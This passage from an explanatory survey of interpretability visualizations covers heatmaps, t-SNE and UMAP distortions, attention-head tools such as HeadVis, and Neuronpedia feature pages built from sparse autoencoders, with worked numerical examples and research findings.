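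Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 models with 7 million to 303 million parameters on three sets of images in which people had outlined the relevant area. In most comparisons, the heatmaps of larger models matched the outlines no better than those of smaller models. The heatmaps of some accurate models had almost no overlap with the outlines. This may mean that the heatmap is wrong, or that it correctly shows a model relying on something outside the outline. The overlap score can't distinguish the two.

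### Text prompts and sketches

Vision–language models match images with text, so a user can enter a phrase and see a heatmap of the area the model associates with it. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked objects such as a "convex mirror" in artworks and then ranked the heatmaps of seven methods. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people guessed from a heatmap which object the model was focusing on. Both tasks favour heatmaps that match human expectations. If a model recognizes the Virgin Mary by a blue robe, a faithful heatmap would mark the robe, but people might rank it below one that marks her face.

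Other researchers have tried to replace the heatmap with a picture that also shows what matters in the highlighted area. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, explain a classifier of facial expressions with a line drawing. Their model first predicts facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, and derives the expression from them. Grad-CAM locates each movement, and a separate network turns the photo into a detailed line drawing. The software picks starting points on the lines in the highlighted areas and draws 24 curves, which it then adjusts to minimize

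L = −cos(sketch, photo) − 0.1 × cos(sketch, label) + 0.01 × curvature

The cosines measure similarity according to CLIP, a vision–language model. The resulting sketch has smooth lines and resembles both the photo and the predicted label.

In an online experiment, 176 people saw photos, sketches and heatmaps for a fraction of a second and chose one of six expressions. When the pictures appeared for only 33 milliseconds, participants matched the model's label more often with the sketches than with the photos. Heatmaps did worst, but they appeared without the photo they normally overlay. Heatmaps combined with the photo did better, although at longer exposures people still identified more of the facial movements from the sketches.

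The experiment tested how quickly people can read a label from a picture, not whether they understand the model. Because the software pushes the sketch towards the predicted label, a wrong prediction could produce a convincing drawing of the wrong expression. Many of the lines also come from the photo through a separate network, so the sketch might well still show a recognizable face in the randomization test. Zhang and colleagues call the sketch a rationalization and say that it does not reveal the model's mechanism. They did not measure whether sketches help people notice a model's mistakes.

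## Maps of internal representations: t-SNE and UMAP

To see how a model represents whole inputs, researchers plot the activations of one of its layers. For each input, the layer produces a list of activations, called a vector or an embedding, which software can treat as the coordinates of a point. Researchers can plot the loan applicant's two activations, 3 and 2, directly. A layer with 768 units gives a point in 768 dimensions, so a projection method has to assign it a position on a two-dimensional map. Many researchers also call the finished map an embedding. A language model produces a separate list for every token, so a tool that plots whole texts has to use one list or combine several.

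The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) maps 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each converted by a language model into a vector of 768 numbers. t-SNE and UMAP produced many clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics, while principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, produced no clear clusters.

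### PCA: a linear projection

PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and uses the two as axes. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original activations, so a position on the map has a definite meaning. Points are always at least as far apart in the original space as they are on the map. Points that overlap on the map may therefore still differ in a direction it leaves out. In the Wikipedia example, the two axes captured only 6.6 percent of the variance.

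### The t-SNE objective

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, doesn't try to preserve all distances. It tries to keep each point's neighbours nearby. It first turns the distances dᵢⱼ between the original vectors into affinities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points k except i, so the affinities of point i add up to 1. The width σᵢ sets how fast affinity falls with distance. The software chooses it separately for each point so that the affinities cover a given effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. A point in a crowded region therefore gets a small width and an isolated point a large one. With n points in total, the affinity of a pair combines both directions:

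pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

For positions y on the map, t-SNE uses a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

Here the sum runs over all pairs of different points. This affinity falls more slowly at long distances, which gives moderately distant points room to spread out. The software then moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

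KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

The t-SNE objective heavily penalizes a map that separates close neighbours in the original space. Pairs that are far apart in that space barely count, so the objective does little to constrain the distance between clusters. t-SNE can also produce different maps depending on where the points start.

Suppose a model processes three texts about football and three about cooking. In one layer, texts on the same topic are 1 unit apart and texts on different topics are 3 units apart. With a perplexity of about 3.4, a football text has an affinity of 0.42 with each of the other two football texts and 0.06 with each cooking text. t-SNE can match these affinities perfectly by putting all the football texts on one spot and all the cooking texts on another, 2.5 units away, so the map no longer shows the differences between texts on the same topic.

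UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which dates from 2018, also starts from neighbours, linking each point to a set number of its nearest ones (15 by default) and giving each link a strength. Both methods work like a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other until the layout settles. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main difference is UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes its clusters tighter. In the Wikipedia maps, UMAP separated broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasized smaller ones, such as individual countries.

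### Why a flat map must distort

At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another. In D dimensions, up to D + 1 points can be equally far apart, so a layer with 768 units can represent 769 texts as all equally different. A two-dimensional map can't preserve these equal distances for even four of the texts. If it places them at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs are 1.41 times as far apart as the adjacent pairs, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the adjacent texts are more alike.

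Preserving only which points are neighbours is less demanding, but it can also fail. Suppose a general article about sport is close to articles on twenty different sports, which are not close to one another. On a page, at most five points can lie within a given distance of a central point and still be more than that distance from one another, so the other fifteen articles end up either too far from the general article or too close to an article on another sport.

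Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for nearly all possible patterns of which points are neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the pattern grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Activations may not resemble a typical pattern, and some simple patterns, such as chains, fit easily in two dimensions. But they found the same growth for typical patterns with built-in clusters, which are closer to what people hope to see on a map.

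### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Earlier mathematical work showed that t-SNE displays clusters if the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) ask whether clusters on the map mean that the data are clustered. This question matters more to someone looking at a map.

Their main construction is an "impostor" dataset, made by adding the same constant to every squared distance. In the formula for p(j|i), the constant multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor and cancels out. The affinities don't change, so t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps for the impostor as for the original. Adding 100 to the squared distances between the six texts has this effect:

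| | Original texts | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a topic | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between topics | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Best t-SNE map | Two spots, 2.5 units apart | Two spots, 2.5 units apart |

A point's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. A t-SNE map can score 1 whether the clusters in the original data are well separated or barely separated. Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has impostors, which are datasets with the same t-SNE map but arbitrarily weak separation. They also built an impostor from real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

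They prove two further results:

- **Tiny differences can change the whole map.** For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from a given number of points, there are two datasets with almost identical distances that produce them. The researchers took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by no more than about 1 percent, and got strikingly different pictures.
- **Extreme outliers look ordinary.** However far a point lies from the rest of the data, the gap around it on a large t-SNE map cannot be much more than 3.3 times the width of all the other points (or 3.3 units, if that width is less than 1). In practice it was rarely more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

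A few added points can also hide real clusters. The researchers mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, representing each as a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 artificial points, placed to connect the topics, could halve the silhouette score of the original articles on the map.

Despite these results, a cluster on a t-SNE map can still be real. An impostor keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so the football texts really are closest to one another, but the map can't show whether they are closer by a factor of three or by 4 percent. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and because t-SNE ignores such a constant, it can reveal clusters that the noise obscures. But when all distances are nearly equal, as is common in high-dimensional data, the same property lets t-SNE turn tiny accidental differences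 into visible structure.

The proofs apply only to t-SNE. In experiments, UMAP also produced similar clusters for the impostor cells and very different plots of the nearly equidistant points, and it hid outliers, often deep inside clusters. Adding a single point changed UMAP's plots less than t-SNE's.

### Repeated runs

Because t-SNE and UMAP both involve chance, a cautious analyst might run them several times and trust whatever stays the same. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) tested this idea in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. They ran UMAP with default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, changing only the random seed, then aligned the maps and measured how far the points had moved.

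Points moved much more in some datasets than in others. For one artificial dataset of circles, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could have reached different conclusions. To address this, the researchers give each point its median position across all runs.

A second dataset was sampled from a three-dimensional bell curve, which has a single dense centre and no clusters. Its maps hardly changed over 1,000 runs, yet they all had denser and sparser patches that the underlying distribution does not have. The patches came from the particular sample of points, which was the same in every run, so changing the seed could not reveal the problem.

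To expose such patterns, Nylund and colleagues added random noise to the data or left out some of the points before each run. Noise of 1 or 5 percent reduced the false patches with little effect on the usual quality scores. Larger amounts blurred the local detail but often improved the overall layout. They also suggest showing the variation, for example by colouring each point by how much it moves or drawing an ellipse around its range of positions. They haven't tested whether these displays help readers.

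### How analysts read the maps

Scientists often use projections in ways that these distortions make risky. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) counts the methods used in 21,249 papers from outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, and closely examines 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Of the 71 papers, 65 percent compared several clusters, 48 percent interpreted whole regions or axes of the map, and 41 percent related positions to another variable, usually by colour. Only 7 percent discussed outliers.

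The papers followed three workflows. The most common was to treat the map itself as the test. For example, one team measured honey with an electronic sensor and took the separation of the points by flower type as evidence that the sensor worked. Other teams used a map to find a hypothesis and then tested it statistically. The rest first checked that known groups appeared on the map, then coloured the same map by new variables to look for further patterns.

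PCA was by far the most frequent method in the 71 papers. This makes some of the conclusions safer, because a gap on a PCA map corresponds to a real gap in the data. But PCA can hide clusters, and Cashman and colleagues consider it a poor choice for finding them. With t-SNE and UMAP, authors often interpreted the distance between clusters, which neither method preserves. Some also read meaning into the four quarters of a map, or ran statistical tests on the projected positions instead of the original data.

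Few of these papers examined the inside of a model. In one that did, physicists used PCA to plot a hidden layer of a network that generates simulated particle events. The study of these papers therefore shows how scientists in general read such maps, and developers who study their own models may read them more or less carefully.

Misreading these maps can have consequences outside research. Nylund and colleagues describe a UMAP map of genomes from a large US study, coloured by the volunteers' self-reported race. Critics objected that its sharp clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined. De Bodt and colleagues note that in a map of a similar dataset, a person with ancestors from two continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two clusters, so the map can make populations look more separate than they are.

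### Testing a pattern in the original dimensions

De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as a way to find hypotheses. A map can reveal something nobody thought to look for, which the researcher can then test on the original vectors. In their own work, they have used maps to find clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as wrong labels and duplicated samples. They advise against using a two-dimensional map as evidence for a definite claim or as the input to further calculations such as clustering.

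For the six texts, a simple test would be to compute the silhouette score from the full vectors, which distinguishes the original from the impostor. If the hypothesis came from the map, the researcher should test it on new texts. Any method that looks for groups will find some that differ, and a test on the same data is likely to confirm them even if they arose by chance.

Other checks measure the map itself. One calculates the fraction of a point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its ten nearest on the map. Another correlates the distances between all pairs of points in the original space with their distances on the map. Across four datasets, t-SNE did best on the neighbour check, and PCA and a related method that preserves distances did best on the correlation. These scores help people choose between maps, but a single score is hard to interpret because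 nobody knows the best score a flat map of that dataset could achieve.

A map of handwritten digits might show only seven groups when the developer expected ten. To find the cause, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich check the links between neighbours before the software draws the map, in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025). Precision is the share of a point's links, weighted by strength, that lead to points with the same label. Recall measures how many of the points with that label it is linked to. If the links already mix the digits, no drawing based on them can separate the groups, and the cause is the vectors or the neighbourhood setting. If the links are good but the groups don't appear, the problem is in the drawing step. The method requires labels for the expected groups.

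A tool can also show the original distances next to the map. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, where each point is a learned feature of the language model Gemma-2 2B instead of an input. Beside a UMAP map, their tool draws a graph whose nodes are small groups of features that are close in the original space, with lines connecting groups that share a member. In one example, two features related to music albums were each other's nearest neighbours, but UMAP distorted their closeness. In the model's middle layers, the UMAP map showed two large clusters where the graph showed many small ones. The graph also depends on settings, such as the maximum group size, so it is not definitive either.

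### Embedding Atlas

Apple's Embedding Atlas (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) is a current viewer for such maps that runs in a web browser. InfoQ (2025) reports that Apple also offers it as a package for Python and for web developers. The user loads a table of texts or images, and the tool converts each item to a vector with a model the user chooses, then projects the vectors with UMAP. In a benchmark, it drew 4 million points smoothly on a laptop processor.

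Ren and colleagues demonstrate it on 196,630 wine reviews. Charts beside the map show each wine's country, price and score, and selecting part of a chart highlights the matching points. In a hypothetical example, an analyst colours the map by country and sees clusters. These could form because wines from the same region taste alike, as the analyst supposes, or because reviewers name the region or the local grapes. The analyst could delete those words, compute new vectors and see whether the clusters remain.

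In the viewer, users can check the map informally by reading the items behind a cluster, comparing the cluster with other columns of the table, and searching for the items most similar to a given one. If the search uses the original vectors, it can reveal neighbours that the map has separated. Contour lines show where points are dense, although UMAP can create dense patches that are not in the original data.

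The published list of Embedding Atlas's features includes no measure of distortion. Its automatic cluster labels also come from the density of points on the map, so they repeat any false clusters and make them look more official. An older viewer, *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020), was built to let analysts inspect how well a t-SNE map preserves distances and neighbourhoods. Ren and colleagues had not yet tested Embedding Atlas with users, so it is unclear how often people would use the checks it does offer. None of the 71 papers that Cashman and colleagues read used the kind of interactive analysis common in visualization research.

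### Similar activations, unknown use

Even an undistorted map would show only which inputs produce similar activations in one layer, not what the rest of the model does with those activations. Suppose the loan model had a third internal unit that responded strongly to age, but the output layer gave it a weight of zero. A map of the activations would group applicants by age, although age had no effect on any decision.

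The scale of the activations also affects the map. Three applicants in the original loan model might have the activations (3, 2), (3, 6) and (1, 2). The third is closest to the first, at a distance of 2, and the second is 4 away. Multiplying the weights and the constant that feed the first unit by ten, and dividing its output weight by ten, leaves every applicant's probability exactly the same but changes the activations to (30, 2), (30, 6) and (10, 2). The second applicant is now closest to the first, and the third is 20 away. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have different maps, so a developer who sees a cluster has to change the activations and observe the output to find out whether the model uses the difference.

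## Attention heads: HeadVis

A language model's attention heads move information from one token to another, which a map of one layer can't show. Most tools for viewing attention heads show only how strongly a head draws on each token, not what information it moves.

### What a head computes and writes

A model might split the text "Well, Sally smiled" into four tokens. At "smiled", a head multiplies the query of "smiled" with the key of each token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. If the query is (1, 2) and the keys are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the scores are 0, 3, 2 and 0. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

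weight of token j = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

Most models first divide the scores by a constant, but this example leaves out that step. The head also computes a value for each token, which is a list of numbers it can pass on, and converts the value to the form used by the model's activations. It then multiplies each converted value by the token's weight and adds the results.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Converted value | Weight × value |
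|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0 | 0.034 | (1, 0) | (0.03, 0) |
| , | 3 | 0.681 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| Sally | 2 | 0.251 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.00) |
| smiled | 0 | 0.034 | (−1, 0) | (−0.03, 0) |

The head writes the vector (0.07, 1.00) to "smiled". The comma gets 68 percent of the attention, so it would have the thickest line in a picture of the attention weights, but nearly all of the vector comes from "Sally".

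*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as performing two separable operations. The query–key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head reads from, and the output–value (OV) circuit determines what information it moves. In large models, a head's query, key and value vectors often have 64 or 128 numbers each.

The mismatch in the example also occurs in real models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both factors in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. A marker that separates two paragraphs got very large attention weights, but its converted values were so small that it contributed little. The larger the marker's weight, the smaller its converted value tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). This supports an earlier suggestion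 that a head attends to the marker when it has nothing useful to move.

### Lines, grids and scatter plots

Early viewers drew only the attention weights. In 2017 Llion Jones built one that connects tokens with lines, drawn thicker for larger weights. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) extended it into BertViz, which adds a grid with a thumbnail for every head because the largest version of BERT produces 384 attention patterns for a single text. A third view shows how the individual numbers in a query and a key produce a weight. In one example, after a sentence that mentioned a doctor and a nurse, a head in GPT-2 linked "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor", which suggests a possible source of gender bias. BertViz did not show the value vectors, which Vig left to future work.

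A head's attention pattern in one sentence may not hold in the next, so *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the queries and keys from 200 sentences together, with a separate scatter plot for each head. It first shifts all the keys by the same amount, which adds a constant to every score for a given query and cancels out in the softmax. After this shift and a rescaling, a query usually lies close to the keys that get high scores. Heads that attend to neighbouring positions often formed spirals or small clumps, which users can spot in a grid of 144 plots. The plots use t-SNE, UMAP or PCA, which distort the distances between points when they reduce the number of dimensions. The plots also leave out the information that the head moves.

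### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many researchers had used attention weights to explain predictions, assuming that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly on recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads text word by word. On film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was only about 0.37. Jain and Wallace also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

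In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their search for alternative attention weights, which changed the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different weights. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the original model's than those Jain and Wallace had found.

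They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, although one of the four datasets showed no such difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful account of a prediction.

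*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends using methods designed to score input words faithfully, such as gradients. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention weights agree with other measures of importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention-based explanations are unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance.

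These objections apply to using attention weights to score each input word (attribution). They matter less for finding out what a head does, since the weights are a real step in its computation. A viewer for studying heads has to cover many texts and show why the head attends to a token and what it outputs.

### How HeadVis works

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, combines these views. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe the tool and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic language model.

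The user starts with a scatter plot in which each dot is a head. Either axis can show the head's layer or a metric, such as the induction score. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Aunt", the head attends to the earlier "Sally", which helps the model predict "Sally" again. The induction score is the head's average attention weight on such pairs of tokens in ordinary text. Heads with extreme values are often the easiest to interpret.

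Clicking on a head opens texts from a large dataset, including those where the head attends most strongly. The colour of each token shows its largest attention weight, and hovering over a token shows which tokens the head attends to from it. Other views list the query and key tokens with the highest average attention and plot the head's queries, keys and outputs with PCA.

The most detailed view splits one attention link into pairs of learned features, using a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A separately trained network first approximates the activations at each token as a sum of learned features. The score before the softmax is then

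score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ + remainder

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query token, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key token, and mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head matches the two. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The remainder covers constant terms and anything the learned features miss. HeadVis uses a similar calculation to split the head's output, which the earlier viewers left out, into pairs of features, one that the head reads and one that it writes.

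The breakdown explains a token's score but not how other tokens' scores affect its attention weight. If the comma's score in "Well, Sally smiled" fell from 3 to 0, the weight on "Sally" would rise from 0.25 to 0.71, although the score of "Sally" and its breakdown would stay the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Users can inspect the other tokens' scores, but they have to work out by hand which ones mattered.

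### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Some heads in the middle layers perform fuzzy induction, a looser form of induction that doesn't require the same word to recur. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The breakdown paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Only the matching was fuzzy; on the output side, the head read a feature for "this is a line break" and wrote one for "say a line break", as in literal copying. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score underrates such heads because it counts only exact repetitions.

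Earlier research had identified a line-width head, which helps the model track the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that in ordinary text the head also links the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the PCA plots of queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because PCA may pick up differences that have no effect on attention.

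The feature pairs suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The attention patterns and the breakdowns had not shown this cut-off, so finding it required changing the input.

Kamath and colleagues had studied attention heads that help the model answer multiple-choice questions. On one question about the end of the Second World War, these heads matched a feature for "about to give an answer" with one for "correct answer". Moving the "correct answer" feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice, which is good evidence that the model used this mechanism on that question.

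In HeadVis, the texts where one of these heads attended most strongly included no multiple-choice questions, and the PCA plots showed a single cloud. The breakdowns of links in other texts, such as a dialogue and a sentiment classification task, involved different features but followed the same template. The head matched "this is the relevant content" with "about to produce that content" and copied the content. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general behaviour. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

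The last head, the **suppression head**, attends between places, people and teams, but less between those that belong together. For example, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. To test this pattern, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other.

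In the model's general activations, a country and its cities are slightly similar (average cosine 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The head's query and key weights turn this into −0.47, which lowers the attention score. For cities in other countries, the figure is close to zero.

Ordinary text was harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The breakdown revealed a feature for Zambia at "a", which an earlier head had written there based on the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The Zambia swap supports the suppression account, but the low median suggests that something else made the link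 from "Ivory" unusually strong. Many of the head's other examples don't clearly fit the pattern either.

### Narrow tasks and the obstacles to interpretation

Luger and colleagues conclude from these heads and earlier research that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across all the data. A head may have several unrelated behaviours, like the line-width head, or the task may be one case of something broader, as seems likely for the answer-selection head. Four hand-picked heads from one model can't show how common this is, but they do show that a label such as "answer-selection head" can be accurate for the prompts someone studied and misleading elsewhere. Similarly, Franco and colleagues found that the pathway for completing a sentence changed with the order of the names or the wording.

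A head may be the wrong unit to study. Luger and colleagues would like to split attention layers into simpler parts with one behaviour each, but list four obstacles. Researchers don't yet know what such parts look like, so they study heads as a substitute. One head can combine several behaviours. A behaviour may also be spread over several heads that make no sense individually, although nobody has confirmed this in a real language model. Finally, even a part with a single behaviour may compare tokens in dozens of independent ways at once, which is hard to draw or describe.

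Studying one link at a time also hides rules that depend on competition, such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B".

Other researchers are working on splitting attention into parts that are easier to interpret. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of queries and keys into a few readable components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a method from Fudan University that replaces attention layers with more interpretable parts.

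### Over 36,000 heads on Neuronpedia

In June 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) demonstrate HeadVis on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 192 heads. They sort the heads by induction score and open one that responds to a repeated species name. Orange lines connect the selected token to the earlier tokens it attends to, and grey lines connect it to the later tokens that attend to it.

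People can use the code in Anthropic's *headvis* to study another model, but they have to write the parts that run the model, or have Claude write them. Splitting a link into feature pairs also requires a set of learned features. Luger and colleagues traced the Zambia feature to an earlier head using a function that ranks all heads by their attention on a chosen link, but the release leaves this function out. Someone with only the public pages may therefore find a puzzling link and be unable to explain it.

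The evidence that HeadVis helps comes from its developers' own case studies. Neither Luger and colleagues nor Lin and Chanin report a user study, so it is unclear how often other people would reach correct conclusions with it. AttentionViz had only slightly more outside feedback, from interviews with a few experts. In a stronger test, users would describe a head and then predict where it attends in new texts, similar to Colin and colleagues' test of heatmaps. The line-width head would be a good test case, because a user who relied on the attention patterns alone would probably predict strong attention for 1990.

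## Neurons and learned features: Neuronpedia pages and neuron atlases

The learned features in HeadVis come from a separate network, which researchers train because the model's own neurons seemed too hard to interpret. A neuron is a unit in the small layered network that processes each token after the attention step, and it produces one activation per token. Since October 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have argued that most neurons can be interpreted.

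### Images made for a single neuron

An early way to show what a neuron in an image model responds to was to generate an image for it. Software starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation a changes with the brightness of every pixel, and moves all the pixels x a small step η in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

Fur or wheels may appear in the image after many steps, with constraints that keep it from looking like static. Some heatmaps use the same kind of gradient but don't change the image.

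In two experiments, ordinary photographs were at least as informative as synthetic images. In 2021, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues asked people which of two new photographs would activate a unit more strongly. Participants were right 82 percent of the time after studying synthetic images and 92 percent after studying photographs that activate the unit. In the second experiment, people predicted how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. Synthetic images raised their accuracy from about 60 percent to just under 70, and photographs helped about as much.

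A single synthetic image can also miss part of what a neuron does. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, so the label "cat face" would be right only some of the time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity, because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

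Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts in this way:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rabbits | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 activates equally for taxes and rabbits, so nobody could label it from its activation alone. Together, the two neurons distinguish all three concepts, as long as a text rarely involves more than one of them.

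### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ) and x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for feature i, dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average of

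L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which favours explanations with few active features. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three directions in the table, all constants are zero, and a text about taxes gives the activations (−1, 1.73). The encoder's strengths are 0 for bridges, 2 for taxes and 0 for rabbits, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly. Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would also rebuild them, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. With λ = 0.2, the first solution has a loss of 0.4 and the second a loss of 1.0, so the penalty favors the solution with only one active concept. The penalty also distorts the result slightly,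 because a strength of 1.9 for taxes has a lower loss of 0.39.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. In the largest autoencoder, 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The model could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them, so a concept without a feature may still be present in the model.

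### What a feature page shows

Neuronpedia has pages for individual features and neurons in dozens of open models, and its search covers more than 50 million of them. It also hosts tools that link features into diagrams or translate whole activations into text. One of the features that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined in *DECODE*, number 13256 in layer 31 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, responds to the word "state". A page for such a feature contains these elements:

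| Element | How the site obtains it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | Runs the model on a text collection and shows the passages with the strongest activations, with the active tokens coloured | Correlation |
| Activation histogram | Counts how often each strength occurs in the collection | Correlation |
| Output tokens promoted | Compares the feature's decoder direction with the model's output weights | Calculation from weights |
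| Label | Asks a language model to describe what the activating texts have in common | Correlation, interpreted by another model |
| Live test | Runs the model on text that the user types in | Intervention on the input |
| Steering | Changes the feature's strength while the model writes | Intervention on an internal value |

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind Neuronpedia's pages for Gemma 2, the family that includes this model. Neuronpedia recorded activations on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in all, and GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature from the examples with the strongest activations. A feature for a rare topic may therefore have few good examples.

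The list of promoted tokens shows which next tokens a feature would make more likely if its direction went straight to the output. Later attention heads and neurons can completely change the effect of a feature in an early layer, so the list is more reliable for features near the end of the model.

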